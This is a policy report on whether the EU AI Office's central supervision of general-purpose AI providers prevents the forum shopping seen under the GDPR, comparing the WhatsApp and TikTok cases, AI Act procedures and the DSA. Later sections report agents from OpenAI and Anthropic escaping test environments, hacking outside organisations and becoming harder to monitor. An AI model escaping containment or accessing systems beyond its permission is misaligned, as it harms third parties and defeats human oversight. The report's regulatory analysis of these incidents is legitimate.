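# Does central supervision of general-purpose AI by the EU AI Office prevent forum shopping?

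## How forum shopping arose under the GDPR and how the AI Act divides supervision

The European Union's AI Act came into force in August 2024 and sets rules for companies that build, sell or use artificial intelligence in the EU. National authorities enforce much of it, but only the European Commission, the EU's executive, supervises the companies that provide general-purpose AI models. These models, such as the large language models behind ChatGPT, can perform a wide range of tasks, and companies can build them into many products. The Commission supervises the providers through a department called the AI Office.

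Part of the case for central supervision of general-purpose AI comes from experience with the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018. In cross-border cases, the GDPR gives the lead to the authority of the country where a company has its main EU establishment. Critics argue that this invites forum shopping, where a company arranges its affairs so that the authority it expects to be most lenient will supervise it. Whether central supervision of AI models removes the problem depends on what went wrong under the GDPR, and critics point to different failures.

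### How a cross-border data protection case works

Each EU country has its own data protection authority (Germany has several). These authorities are represented on the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which issues guidelines and settles disputes between them. When a company handles personal data through offices in several countries, or does so from one country but substantially affects people in others, Article 56 of the GDPR makes one authority the lead.

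The lead authority is the one in the country where the company has its "main establishment", normally the seat of its central administration in the EU. If a different EU office decides why and how the company uses personal data, and has the power to put those decisions into practice, that office counts as the main establishment instead. The EDPB's *Guidelines 8/2022 on identifying a controller or processor's lead supervisory authority* (2023) give the example of a bank with its headquarters in Frankfurt, whose insurance department in Vienna takes all decisions on insurance data. A German authority leads on the banking data and the Austrian authority on the insurance data.

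The company names its own main establishment. Other authorities can challenge the claim, and the company then has to prove it. The EDPB states that the GDPR "does not permit 'forum shopping'", but its guidelines only rule out calling an office the main establishment when nobody there takes the relevant decisions. A 2024 EDPB opinion encourages authorities to check whether a European headquarters really has the authority to decide, according to Mondaq's *Stricter rules for the GDPR's one-stop-shop*. A company that actually moves its decision-makers to Dublin or Luxembourg passes this test whatever its motive.

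Companies have a strong incentive to have a main establishment in the EU, because a company without any establishment there gets no lead authority and must deal separately with the authority of every member state where it is active.

Under Article 60, the lead authority investigates, writes a draft decision and sends it to the other authorities concerned. An authority is concerned if the company has an office in its country, the processing substantially affects residents there, or someone has complained to it. Any of these authorities can file a "relevant and reasoned objection". If the lead authority does not accept the objection, it must refer the dispute to the EDPB under Article 65. The EDPB has one month to decide by a two-thirds majority, which it can extend by a second month in a complex case. If it still has not decided, it has two more weeks to do so by a simple majority. Its decision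 binds the national authorities, and the lead authority then has a month to adopt a final decision based on it.

### WhatsApp, 2018 to 2021

WhatsApp, which Facebook bought in 2014, had its only EU establishment in Dublin, so Ireland's Data Protection Commission led the inquiry into whether it told people clearly enough what it did with their data. The Irish regulator opened the inquiry on 10 December 2018, and its investigator finished in September 2019. It sent a draft decision to the other data protection authorities on 24 December 2020, two years after opening the inquiry.

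The Irish authority found that WhatsApp had given users 59 per cent of the information the law entitled them to, and had given none to non-users whose numbers were in a user's address book. By the authority's own estimate, which the EDPB later cited, these failings appeared to affect about 63 per cent of the population of the European Economic Area (the EU plus Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway). Yet its draft proposed a fine of only €30 million to €50 million, according to Hunton Privacy Blog's *Irish Commissioner Fines WhatsApp €225 Million for GDPR Violations* (2021). Eight authorities objected to parts of the draft. Germany's federal authority calculated that the fine came to at most €0.11 per person affected, and argued that other companies would learn from it that even total disregard for data protection law costs little.

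Ireland did not follow the objections and referred the dispute to the EDPB on 3 June 2021. Eight weeks later the EDPB's *Binding decision 1/2021* (2021) instructed it to raise the fine. The Irish authority had treated turnover as relevant to the legal maximum. The EDPB held that turnover, measured across the whole Facebook group, can also count in setting the fine itself. The EDPB also added further infringements, told Ireland to take all the infringements into account and not just the gravest, and cut WhatsApp's time to comply from six months to three. On 2 September 2021 Ireland announced a fine of €225 million, four and a half times the top of its original range. The Irish Data Protection Commission's own account, *Decision concerning WhatsApp Ireland Ltd*, attributes the increase to the EDPB's instruction.

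Stricter authorities therefore overruled a more lenient one on the size of the fine, but the authorities disagreed less about the substance. Other authorities left the great majority of the Irish findings uncontested (The Journal, 2021), and the EDPB rejected several objections, including Hungarian and Italian arguments that WhatsApp had broken the law intentionally.

The case also shows how much the lead authority still controls. The German authority considered WhatsApp's handling of non-users' data unlawful in itself, a more serious charge than poor transparency. The EDPB could not decide the point because the Irish authority's file did not contain enough material. The EDPB can correct a draft under Article 65, but only once the lead authority has produced one, and it depends on the lead authority having asked the right questions. The fine came 33 months after the inquiry opened, and the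 other authorities did not receive the draft until more than 24 of those months had passed.

After the fine, WhatsApp sued the EDPB, and the General Court, the EU's lower court, dismissed the action as inadmissible. In February 2026, more than seven years after the inquiry began, the Court of Justice of the European Union reversed that ruling in *WhatsApp Ireland v European Data Protection Board* (2026) and sent the case back to the General Court to consider the merits.

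### Did companies choose Ireland for its regulator?

Ireland also leads supervision of Facebook because the company has its European headquarters there, according to Cyprus Mail's *Is WhatsApp compliant with privacy laws* (2021). It leads supervision of X and TikTok as well. OpenAI's new Irish company brought it under the lead-authority system in February 2024, after authorities in several countries had opened investigations into ChatGPT, according to Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026).

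TikTok's arrival is the most telling example because it happened during a case. The French and Swedish authorities had already asked the EDPB what should happen if a company moved during an investigation. Under the EDPB's *Opinion 8/2019 on the competence of a supervisory authority* (2019), a case passes to the authority of the new country if there is no final decision yet and the move is real, lasting and proven. The new lead authority can use the evidence its predecessor gathered.

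In 2020 the Dutch authority began investigating how TikTok treated children's privacy. TikTok had no European head office at the time, so any national authority could act. TikTok then established operations in Ireland. The Dutch authority kept only the issue of TikTok's English-language privacy statement, because that violation had already ended, and fined the company €750,000 in July 2021. It handed its other findings to the Irish authority, according to its press release (EDPB, *Dutch DPA*, 2021).

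The presence of these companies in Ireland does not prove that they sought lenient regulation. Apple, Google and Facebook had all settled there before the GDPR applied, and Ireland's low corporate tax rate and English-speaking workforce gave them reasons unrelated to data protection. A later arrival such as TikTok had good reason to open a European headquarters somewhere, if only to avoid dealing with each national authority separately, and its competitors were already in Dublin. The timing is suggestive of forum shopping, but it is also consistent with these other reasons.

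TikTok's later fines also count against the idea of a safe haven. The Irish case ended in September 2023 with a fine of €345 million, as NL Times' *TikTok fined €345 million in data privacy case* (2023) reported, although this came more than two years after the Dutch handover. In 2025 Ireland's Data Protection Commission fined TikTok a further €530 million over transfers of European users' data to China. Both fines are among the largest under the GDPR. In August 2024 the Irish authority also asked the Irish High Court to stop X from using EU users' public posts to train the chatbot Grok, and X agreed to stop.

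The heavy fines weaken the claim that Ireland is lenient today. They are weaker evidence of how it acted in the GDPR's first years, for which the WhatsApp draft is a better guide. Under the GDPR, a company can still change its supervisor by moving its decision-makers, even if it no longer gains much by choosing Ireland.

### Three different complaints

Criticism of the GDPR's enforcement usually mixes three complaints, and a remedy for one of them may do nothing for the others.

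Strictly speaking, the complaint about forum shopping is that a company can choose its supervisor, because where it puts its European management decides which authority leads on its cases. This does harm only if authorities differ in how strict, quick or well equipped they are. The direct remedy is to stop a company's location from determining its supervisor.

Under-enforcement means too few, too slow or too weak enforcement actions, whoever the supervisor is. One example is the two years of work that led to a draft fine of €30 million to €50 million. Another is Luxembourg's €746 million fine against Amazon in 2021, which a Luxembourg court annulled in March 2026, as the Cross-Border Data Forum reported. The court largely upheld the findings against Amazon but found that the authority had not properly assessed fault and proportionality before setting the penalty. A severe authority can therefore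 also end up with no fine. This gives some support to the Irish authority, which had declined to treat WhatsApp's conduct as intentional partly because it feared losing in court.

Divergent interpretation occurs when authorities disagree about what the law means. WhatsApp, for example, converted the phone numbers of non-users into scrambled codes. The Irish authority considered the codes anonymous, which would have put them outside the GDPR. Six other authorities objected, and the EDPB ruled that the codes, stored together with the phone numbers of the users they were linked to, were personal data. Such a disagreement can arise even if the company has not moved and the authorities on both sides are equally diligent. The EDPB's binding decisions resolve these disagreements fairly well, but only after a dispute has reached it.

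In November 2025, the EU adopted Regulation (EU) 2025/2518 to improve the procedure for cross-border cases. It introduces common criteria for admitting complaints, stronger procedural rights for complainants and companies, and binding deadlines for investigations, according to CADE's *EU adopts new procedural rules to streamline cross-border GDPR enforcement*. McCann FitzGerald's *New Regulation to Streamline Cross-Border GDPR Enforcement* attributes the need for the regulation to differences between national procedures, which had hindered the lead-authority system. The regulation has been in force since 1 January 2026 but applies only to cross-border cases opened or complaints lodged after 2 April 2027, according to Matheson's *New era for cross-border GDPR enforcement*. It therefore mainly addresses slow enforcement, which is one part of under-enforcement, and leaves in place the rule that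 a company's main establishment determines its lead authority.

The AI Act goes further for general-purpose models by giving supervision to a single authority, the EU AI Office. Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, argues that central enforcement avoids the fragmentation that slowed the GDPR across national authorities, some of which critics have accused of inconsistency and a lack of resources. Having a single authority removes inconsistency between authorities, but that authority can still lack resources, and Christoph considers the AI Office short of staff for its task.

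### Models, systems, providers and deployers

The scope of central supervision depends on two distinctions in the AI Act. The first is between general-purpose AI models and AI systems. A general-purpose AI model is a trained component that can do many things. An AI system is a product that someone uses, such as a chatbot or a tool for sorting job applications, and it may be built on such a model.

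The Act also distinguishes providers from deployers. A provider develops a model or a system, or has someone develop it, and offers it under its own name. A deployer uses a system in its work. Suppose one company trains a language model, a software firm builds a hiring tool on it, and a supermarket chain uses the tool to choose staff. The first company is the provider of the model, the software firm is the provider of the system, and the supermarket chain is a deployer. The software firm is also called a downstream provider because it builds on a model. One company can hold several of these roles. OpenAI, for example, provides both its GPT models and ChatGPT, the chatbot that runs on them.

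Providers and deployers have different duties even where the subject is the same. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the AI Omnibus, amended the AI Act in July 2026 and banned AI systems that produce realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. A provider breaks the ban if it markets a system for that purpose, or if such images are a foreseeable and reproducible result of its system and it has not taken reasonable precautions. A deployer breaks the ban only if it uses a system to make such images.

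The Commission supervises providers of general-purpose models and can fine them. National authorities supervise most AI systems, except for certain groups that the AI Omnibus assigned to the AI Office. The Act has no equivalent of the GDPR's lead authority for either models or systems. A national market surveillance authority checks the AI systems on its own country's market, wherever the provider has its headquarters. If a software firm in Dublin builds a hiring tool on another company's model and sells the tool in France, the French authorities can check the tool, and the Commission supervises the company that made the model.

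## How the Commission supervises model providers, and whether a provider can choose its supervisor

Article 88 of the AI Act gives the Commission sole power over model providers and requires it to entrust the work to the AI Office. The two are legally the same, because Article 3 states that any mention of the AI Office in the Act means the Commission. The law firm Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) sets out these provisions as they have stood since July 2026. A national authority cannot open its own case against a model provider that breaches its duties. It can only ask the Commission to act, and only where it needs this help for its own tasks.

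The official reason for central supervision is to use expertise and synergies at EU level, according to Recital 162, an explanatory passage printed beside the article in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 88 Enforcement of the Obligations of Providers of General-Purpose AI Models*. The recital does not mention forum shopping.

### What providers must do, and since when

Article 53 requires providers of general-purpose models to keep technical documentation, give downstream providers the information they need, have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, and publish a summary of the content used for training. A provider that releases its model openly under a free licence is exempt from the first two requirements, unless the model carries systemic risk.

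Providers of models with systemic risk, the most capable class, have further duties under Article 55. They must test their models, including by deliberately trying to make them misbehave, and reduce the risks the models could pose across the EU. They must also report serious incidents to the AI Office and protect their models against cyberattacks.

These duties have applied since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. In the year between, the AI Office received information from providers and held "technical compliance dialogues" with them, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini. Providers of models that were on the EU market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to bring those models into compliance. One company may therefore have a new model that the Commission can already investigate and an older one that still has time.

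### A case from first suspicion to court

A case can start in several ways. The AI Office can act on its own initiative. A scientific panel of independent experts can send it an alert if the panel suspects that a model poses a concrete risk at EU level or belongs in the systemic-risk class. A downstream provider can complain about the company whose model it uses, and a national market surveillance authority can ask the Commission to step in. Article 89 does not give members of the public the right to complain about a model provider, but under Article 85 they can complain to a market surveillance authority, which could then turn to the Commission.

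Wilson Sonsini reports that the AI Office prefers to begin with an informal dialogue and may use its formal powers if that does not resolve its concerns. The first of these powers is a request for information under Article 91. The Commission can ask for the documentation the provider must keep and for anything else it needs to assess compliance. It must state the request's purpose, a deadline and the fines for a false or incomplete answer. The AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

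If the answers are insufficient, the AI Office can evaluate the model itself under Article 92, after consulting the board of member state representatives. It can also evaluate a model to investigate systemic risks. Under *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755*, the Commission can demand the model's source code, its weights (the numbers, set during training, that determine how the model behaves) and access to the infrastructure that hosts it. It can ask for every level of access that the provider's own employees have, and can make the provider switch off logging that would show what the evaluators did. If it appoints outside experts, it must look at their contracts with any provider over at least the previous 12 months. The regulation has been in force since 10 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*.

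Article 93 then allows the Commission to request that a provider comply with Article 53, or restrict, withdraw or recall its model. The Commission can also request that the provider reduce a systemic risk, but only if an evaluation has given rise to "serious and substantiated concern". It can fine a provider that does not comply with a request. Alternatively, the provider of a model with systemic risk can offer commitments, and the Commission can make them binding and end the matter.

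In urgent cases, the implementing regulation lets the Commission order interim measures without going through all these steps. It can, for example, keep a model off the market if it sees a risk of serious damage and a breach seems likely at first sight. A provider might well challenge this power in court, because it appears in the Commission's own regulation and not in Articles 88 to 94 or 101 of the Act.

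Under Article 101, the Commission can fine a provider that acted intentionally or negligently up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The same ceiling applies whether the provider broke one of its duties, gave false information, refused access to its model or ignored a measure under Article 93. Christoph describes a lower ceiling of 1 per cent or €7.5 million for failures over information and access, but those figures come from Article 99(5), which concerns false or incomplete answers to national authorities and to the bodies that certify AI systems. A provider with a turnover of €10 billion that refuses to let the AI Office evaluate its model therefore risks a fine of up to €300 million, not €100 million.

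Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send the provider its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a written reply. The Commission has five years from the end of the conduct to impose the fine. Each investigative step restarts that period, up to a normal maximum of ten years. Neither the Act nor the implementing regulation sets any other deadline for finishing a case, so an investigation could be as slow as Ireland's investigation of WhatsApp.

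The provider can challenge the fine before the Court of Justice of the European Union, which can cancel, reduce or increase it.

National authorities have a much smaller role in this procedure than under the GDPR. The AI Office consults them through the board before an evaluation and informs the board of some of its measures, but they cannot object to a draft decision and force a binding vote, as they did under the GDPR to raise WhatsApp's fine. No other authority can therefore make the Commission reconsider if it proposes too small a fine for a model provider.

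### Moving the European office

Suppose an American developer offers a general-purpose model throughout the EU. Its subsidiary in Dublin serves as its authorised representative. Article 54 requires providers from outside the EU to appoint such a representative before they put a model on the market, except for openly released models without systemic risk. The developer hopes for gentler treatment in Portugal, so it moves the subsidiary to Lisbon.

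Article 54 only requires the representative to be "established in the Union", so a representative in Lisbon meets the requirement as well as one in Dublin. The representative must keep the technical documentation available for ten years and answer the AI Office's questions, but its location gives the Portuguese authorities no power over the model. The table compares this with what would happen to the company's data protection cases under the GDPR if the people who decide how it uses personal data also actually moved to Lisbon.

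| Stage of a case | AI Act, duties of model providers | GDPR, cross-border cases |
|---|---|---|
| Opening an investigation | The Commission, before and after the move | The Irish authority before the move, the Portuguese authority after it |
| A case already under way | Stays with the Commission | Passes to the Portuguese authority if there is no final decision yet |
| Requesting documents | The Commission, from the provider or its representative in Lisbon | The Portuguese authority leads |
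| Examining the product and requiring changes | The Commission | The Portuguese authority drafts a decision, and other authorities concerned can object |
| Imposing a fine | The Commission | The Portuguese authority, following the EDPB if there is a dispute |
| Challenging the fine | The Court of Justice of the European Union | The Portuguese courts |

The last row matters because national courts can annul fines, as a court in Luxembourg did with Amazon's. Under the GDPR, a company can change both its supervisor and the judges who review its fines by moving, but a model provider can change neither under the AI Act.

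Being European does not change who supervises a provider. The French company Mistral AI has the same supervisor as OpenAI. A provider's location has a minor effect for the AI systems that the AI Office supervises. Under the European Union's AI Omnibus, it determines which national authority receives information about serious incidents and copies of the AI Office's requests, but the AI Office remains in charge.

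The developer may still have a reason to move, because the AI Act leaves the GDPR in place. If it trains its model on personal data, the Portuguese data protection authority would take over as lead authority for that processing. The move would thus change who supervises the developer under the GDPR, while the Commission would remain its supervisor under the AI Act.

### The Code of Practice: a choice of route

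Providers can choose how to show that they comply. The main route is the Code of Practice, a voluntary document that independent experts drafted and the Commission published on 10 July 2025. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) describes its three chapters. The transparency chapter includes a standard form for documenting a model, and the copyright chapter explains how to set up the policy that Article 53 requires. The safety and security chapter sets out how to manage systemic risks and is relevant only to the few companies with the most advanced models.

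Some 26 companies were among the first to sign the Commission's AI Code, according to Euronews' *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* (2025). In September 2026 the Commission listed 21 signatories to the whole Code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. Elon Musk's company xAI has signed only the safety and security chapter, so it must show by other means that it meets its transparency and copyright duties. Meta refused to sign, and the Chinese developers Alibaba and DeepSeek are not on the list either.

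Although Meta did not sign the Code, it has the same supervisor as the signatories and faces the same maximum fine. Signatories can point to the measures in the Code, but Meta must demonstrate "alternative adequate means" of compliance, and the Commission judges whether those are sufficient.

Signing the Code may also affect how closely the Commission supervises a provider. The European Commission's *General FAQ* says that signatories benefit from "increased trust". Christoph notes from the Commission's guidelines that companies that do not sign can expect more requests for information and will have to answer in more detail. When the Commission confirmed the Code in August 2025, Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* that signatories were also expected to face smaller fines. Article 101 provides some basis for this, because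 it obliges the Commission to take commitments under the Code into account when it sets a fine.

A company can therefore choose to be supervised more lightly, as a forum shopper would. However, it has to accept specific commitments in return, and the AI Office can check whether it keeps them. The Commission also decides how much lighter the supervision will be, and it can change that decision. A company that moves to a lenient country under the GDPR accepts no such conditions. The arrangement is weaker in that companies can sign single chapters of the Code, as xAI did, and can sign at any time. A company could stay outside the Code for as long as it finds the extra questions less burdensome than the commitments.

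The Code also gives signatories less legal protection than its official status might suggest. Under the old Article 56(6), the AI Office and the board assessed whether a code was adequate, and the Commission could then approve it through an implementing act, a binding legal measure, and give it "general validity" throughout the EU. The AI Omnibus removed this power of approval. The Commission now assesses whether a code covers the duties in Articles 53 and 55, taking "utmost account" of the board's opinion, and publishes the result. It has found the Code adequate.

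A recital in the AI Omnibus explains that codes do not need approval because they have limited legal effect and give no presumption of conformity. European harmonised standards do give such a presumption, so a provider that follows a standard counts as compliant on the points it covers unless someone shows otherwise. A signatory to the Code has useful evidence of compliance, but the Commission can still find that it broke the law. Articles 53 and 55 of the amended Act still refer to an "approved" code, although the Act no longer contains a procedure for approving one. The recital indicates that providers can rely on a code that the Commission has assessed as adequate.

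The change also makes it harder to bring companies such as Meta under the Code against their will. "General validity" might have given the Code some force over companies that had not signed it, although the old text did not define the phrase. The Commission can still impose common rules under Article 56(9) if the AI Office finds a code inadequate, but it considers the present Code adequate.

### Disputing the classification

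The Commission supervises only general-purpose models, so a provider that cannot change its supervisor might argue that its model is too specialised for the rules to apply. This could work for a model that only predicts the weather, but it is hardly plausible for a large language model that can translate, write programs and summarise contracts. Even if the argument succeeded, the provider would not gain a supervisor of its choice, and national authorities could still check the products built on the model.

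A provider is more likely to dispute whether its model poses systemic risk, because that classification brings the most expensive duties. Under Article 51, a model is presumed to belong in this class if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (basic calculations). The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of the model reaching the threshold, or of learning that it will. The provider can argue in the notification that its model is an exception and poses no systemic risk, but it must prove this, and the Commission decides.

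The Commission can still designate a model below the threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from the scientific panel, if the model's capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of models above it. A provider with new reasons can ask the Commission to reassess the designation after six months. The Commission can also change the threshold through a delegated act, which takes effect unless the European Parliament or the Council objects.

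A provider that wins this argument no longer has to meet the extra duties in Article 55, which may be worth a great deal of money to it. It still has to meet the duties in Article 53 that apply to its model, and the Commission still supervises it, so it has not moved to a more lenient authority.

### Staying out of the EU market

A developer can avoid the Commission's supervision by not offering its model in the EU, though it then gives up its European customers for that model. The Act applies to providers that place a model on the EU market, wherever they are based, including by supplying it free of charge in the course of business. Withholding a model is not forum shopping, because the developer escapes every supervisor under these rules rather than picking a lenient one, but it does limit what central supervision can achieve.

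The Act is less clear about models that a developer has built but is still testing or using internally. Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development from the Act before a model reaches the market. Yet Article 55 requires providers of models with systemic risk to assess risks that may stem from "the development" of those models, and the duty to notify the Commission can arise before release.

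In the summer of 2026, an OpenAI agent escaped from its testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, and an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. The AI Office sent both companies requests for information, but legal experts disagree about whether the Act applies, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises a Euronews report.

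On 11 September 2026, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said that the Act was "fully enforced" and that the Commission could recall models in extreme cases. But the Commission would not say which versions of the companies' models were available in the EU, as Cornelißen (2026) reported in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*. This could matter because a provider whose model was already on the EU market has little room to argue that the Act does not apply to it. If the model was not on the market, the provider can invoke the exclusion for testing. A broad reading of that exclusion would let developers keep their most capable models outside the AI Office's supervision until they released them.

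## Whether the AI Office can enforce: staff, money, independence and the comparison with the DSA

A company cannot escape the AI Office by moving, but central supervision achieves little if the AI Office lacks the staff, money or political freedom to act. The Commission gained the power to fine model providers only on 2 August 2026. It has a longer record under the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online platforms, which also gives it central powers over large and mostly American companies.

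### Staff and budget

At the end of July 2026 the AI Office had 145 staff in six teams, as Soares reported in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (2026). The regulation and compliance team had 34 people and the AI safety team 38.

Other published counts differ slightly. Pisonero Hernández, in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*, reports that Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's Executive Vice-President for technology, told an MEP that the AI Office had more than 140 staff, including over 40 in AI safety. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, gives 36 for the unit that evaluates models. The 36 and the "over 40" probably describe the AI safety team at slightly different times. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, an organisation that campaigns for firm enforcement, told Soares that only about 35 people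 work on enforcement, which is roughly the size of either the safety or the compliance team alone. The compliance team also works on the rules for AI systems, so the number of people supervising model providers is probably between 35 and 72, the total for both teams.

Outside estimates of the staff the AI Office needs are much higher. The think tank Pour Demain recommended at least 160 by 2030 for supervising general-purpose models, as Christoph reports. Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament, called for at least 200 in the compliance and safety teams, according to Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*. The two teams have less than half the staff Pour Demain recommended and just over a third of the number Voss called for. However, Pour Demain and Voss both want strong enforcement, and neither could draw on actual cases, because the AI Office did not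 yet have its powers.

The Commission has proposed 38 more posts for the new enforcement tasks, subject to the EU's 2027 budget. MLex's *EU's AI Office seeks over 50 staff to support centralized operations* gives a figure of 53, but for a plan that also includes a regulatory sandbox, where companies can try out AI under supervision. Even if all 38 people joined the compliance and safety teams, those teams would have only 110 people.

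The member states' governments have neither objected to the posts nor clearly approved them. In its position of 4 September 2026, the Council accepted the Commission's staffing plans as proposed, according to the Council of the EU's *Draft general budget of the European Union for the financial year 2027* (2026). The document does not mention the AI Office, and the European Parliament must also agree to the final budget. The Council expects "stable staffing levels" across the EU institutions, so extra staff for the AI Office may have to come from other departments.

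The AI Office also struggles to fill new posts. Transformer reported that the office had just over 125 staff in 2025 and planned to recruit another 35 by the end of the year. That would have brought it to about 160, but it had only 145 the following summer. It advertised salaries of $55,000 to $120,000, far below what AI companies pay. Hiring took several months, and candidates had to be EU citizens. The United Kingdom's AI Security Institute, which studies advanced models but has no comparable law to enforce, can hire people of nearly all nationalities. It had around 250 staff in August 2025, and at least two people had left the AI Office to join it. According to Mätzler, the AI Office has since appointed a lead scientific adviser, filling one important vacancy.

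Less information is available about the budget. Transformer cites a €46.5 million figure from the Center for Future Generations, a think tank, and compares it with the British institute's initial £100 million. The figure has no year or breakdown, so it indicates the scale of the AI Office's funding but not its annual spending on enforcement. The Digital Europe Programme pays for some of the Commission's work on AI, and the Council wants to give it €55 million less for 2027 than the Commission proposed. The Council does not say whether this would reduce the AI Office's funding.

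These numbers do not rule out effective supervision, because only a few companies make the most capable models, and Touzet recommends concentrating on them. The AI Office can also use the scientific panel, whose members took office in June 2026. The Office is much less able to check what providers tell it, as Pour Demain and other organisations point out in an open letter summarised by Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*. The most demanding duties rest on providers' own declarations, and the letter asks the EU to build the capacity to verify those declarations, for example on computing power and test results.

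### The first requests for information

The AI Office first used its formal powers on 24 August 2026, three weeks after it gained them. It sent information requests to more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia, according to *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026).

The questions varied by company. More than 30 had to explain how they comply with EU copyright rules, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. The Commission chose developers that had not published the required summary of their training data or had ignored its informal questions about copyright. Some developers of the most advanced models also had to describe how they stop people or AI from stealing a model, how much access they give outside evaluators, and how they monitor a model's use after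 release. Virkkunen said the Commission had left out some providers because it was already in close dialogue with them.

The requests were made under Article 91, which obliges the provider to supply the information. Their title, "Simple request for information", could suggest that a reply was optional, because under the DSA and EU competition law a company can leave a "simple" request unanswered without risking a fine. According to Euractiv, the Commission would in practice send a second request, and a company could face a fine only if it still did not answer.

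Inside IT's *EU will von OpenAI und Anthropic Klarheit über KI-Risiken* (2026) reported that in October Virkkunen named OpenAI and Anthropic among the recipients and said several Chinese companies had also received binding requests. Models from both American companies had broken out of tests during the summer and hacked outside organisations. Constantin's *'AI must remain under human direction'* (2026) reported that the companies had already given the AI Office documents voluntarily, but that the Office found them insufficient.

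More questions followed in the autumn, some of them from the scientific panel. The AI Office asked both companies about every case in which a model had escaped containment, whether the EU was affected, and what they had changed as a result, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*. Uuk writes that it also asked about reports that the newest models are becoming harder to monitor. The panel's experts had warned Virkkunen that many incidents may go unreported, which limits what the AI Office can learn by asking about known incidents.

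By 6 December 2026 the Commission had made no formal finding against any model provider and fined none. Its spokesperson said it had only sent requests for information and was assessing the replies, according to The Next Web's *EU readies OpenAI and Anthropic probes over agent hacks, Bloomberg reports* (2026). Bloomberg's sources expected formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic to open in December or January.

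### Does the Act cover models that are still being tested?

An investigation would have to deal with the Act's exclusion for research and testing before release. Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews that the Act "very clearly doesn't apply" to such work. He thinks that the legislators never foresaw agents escaping during tests, and that it would be a stretch to treat an escaped agent as one its developer had put into service.

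Bot Mutiny reports that an unnamed Commission official gave Euronews the opposite view. The official said the Commission would not enforce the Act during testing, but could do so if a model escaped and affected the EU market. The Commission compares such an escape to a virus leaking from a laboratory. Hugging Face, the platform that OpenAI's agent hacked, operates worldwide, and the incident affected customers in the EU.

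The comparison explains why a regulator would want to act, but the Act gives limited support for doing so. The exclusion depends on whether a model has reached the market, not on where it causes damage. The exclusion does not cover "testing in real world conditions", but the Act defines this as trying out a system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory, which hardly describes an accidental escape.

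The Commission has a better argument under Article 55, which requires providers to assess risks from development. Bloomberg's sources said that the incidents could count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. The breach would then be the provider's poor risk management, with the escape as evidence. A company that had not yet released its model in the EU could reply that its Article 55 duties had not begun. Stan reports that OpenAI's flagship model, Sol, was one of the two models involved in the Hugging Face incident, so the date OpenAI began offering it in Europe could matter a great deal.

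Despite the disagreement, both companies have answered the AI Office's requests for information. The EU courts would have to settle the disagreement if the Commission fined one of the companies and it appealed.

### The Commission's record under the Digital Services Act

Under the DSA, the Commission supervises very large online platforms and search engines, meaning those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Christoph considers this supervision the closest precedent for the AI Office's work.

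| | AI Act: providers of general-purpose models | DSA: very large platforms and search engines |
|---|---|---|
| The Commission's exclusive powers | All the duties of model providers | Only the extra duties of very large services |
| Staff | 72 in the compliance and safety teams, out of 145 | A larger staff, according to Christoph |
| Funding | The EU budget | An annual fee on the services |
| Time from opening a case to a decision | No formal case by 6 December 2026 | Almost two years in the case against X |
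| Maximum fine | 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | 6 per cent of worldwide annual turnover |

The AI Act centralises supervision more completely than the DSA does. Under the DSA, the Commission and the authority of the country where a very large platform is established both enforce the platform's ordinary duties, such as handling users' complaints. Ireland's media regulator can act against a platform based in Dublin, unless the Commission has already opened a case about the same conduct. A platform's location therefore still has some influence on who supervises it.

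DSA supervision has more secure funding than AI Act supervision. Under the DSA, the Commission can charge each very large service a yearly fee for the cost of supervision, up to 0.05 per cent of its worldwide net income. The AI Act has no such fee for model providers, so the AI Office has to compete with other spending in each year's budget. Copying the DSA's fee would not necessarily solve this, because companies that make a loss pay nothing, which could exempt some AI developers. Meta and TikTok also challenged their fees in court, and in September 2025 the General Court annulled the fee decisions for both companies because the Commission had set out its calculation method in the wrong type of legal act.

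The case against X shows how long central enforcement can take. The Commission opened it on 18 December 2023, less than four months after the first very large platforms had to comply with the DSA. It sent X its preliminary findings in July 2024. On 5 December 2025 it fined X €120 million because the platform's blue check marks misled users, its advertising database was inadequate and it obstructed researchers' access to data. This was the first fine under the DSA, and the part of the case about illegal content and disinformation remained open.

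Ireland's WhatsApp inquiry took 33 months to produce a fine, so the Commission was only somewhat faster with X. The Irish case also had to go through the EDPB's dispute procedure, a step that Commission cases do not have. If the Commission opened a case against OpenAI in December 2026 and took as long as it did with X, it would reach a decision in late 2028. By then OpenAI would probably have replaced the models concerned several times.

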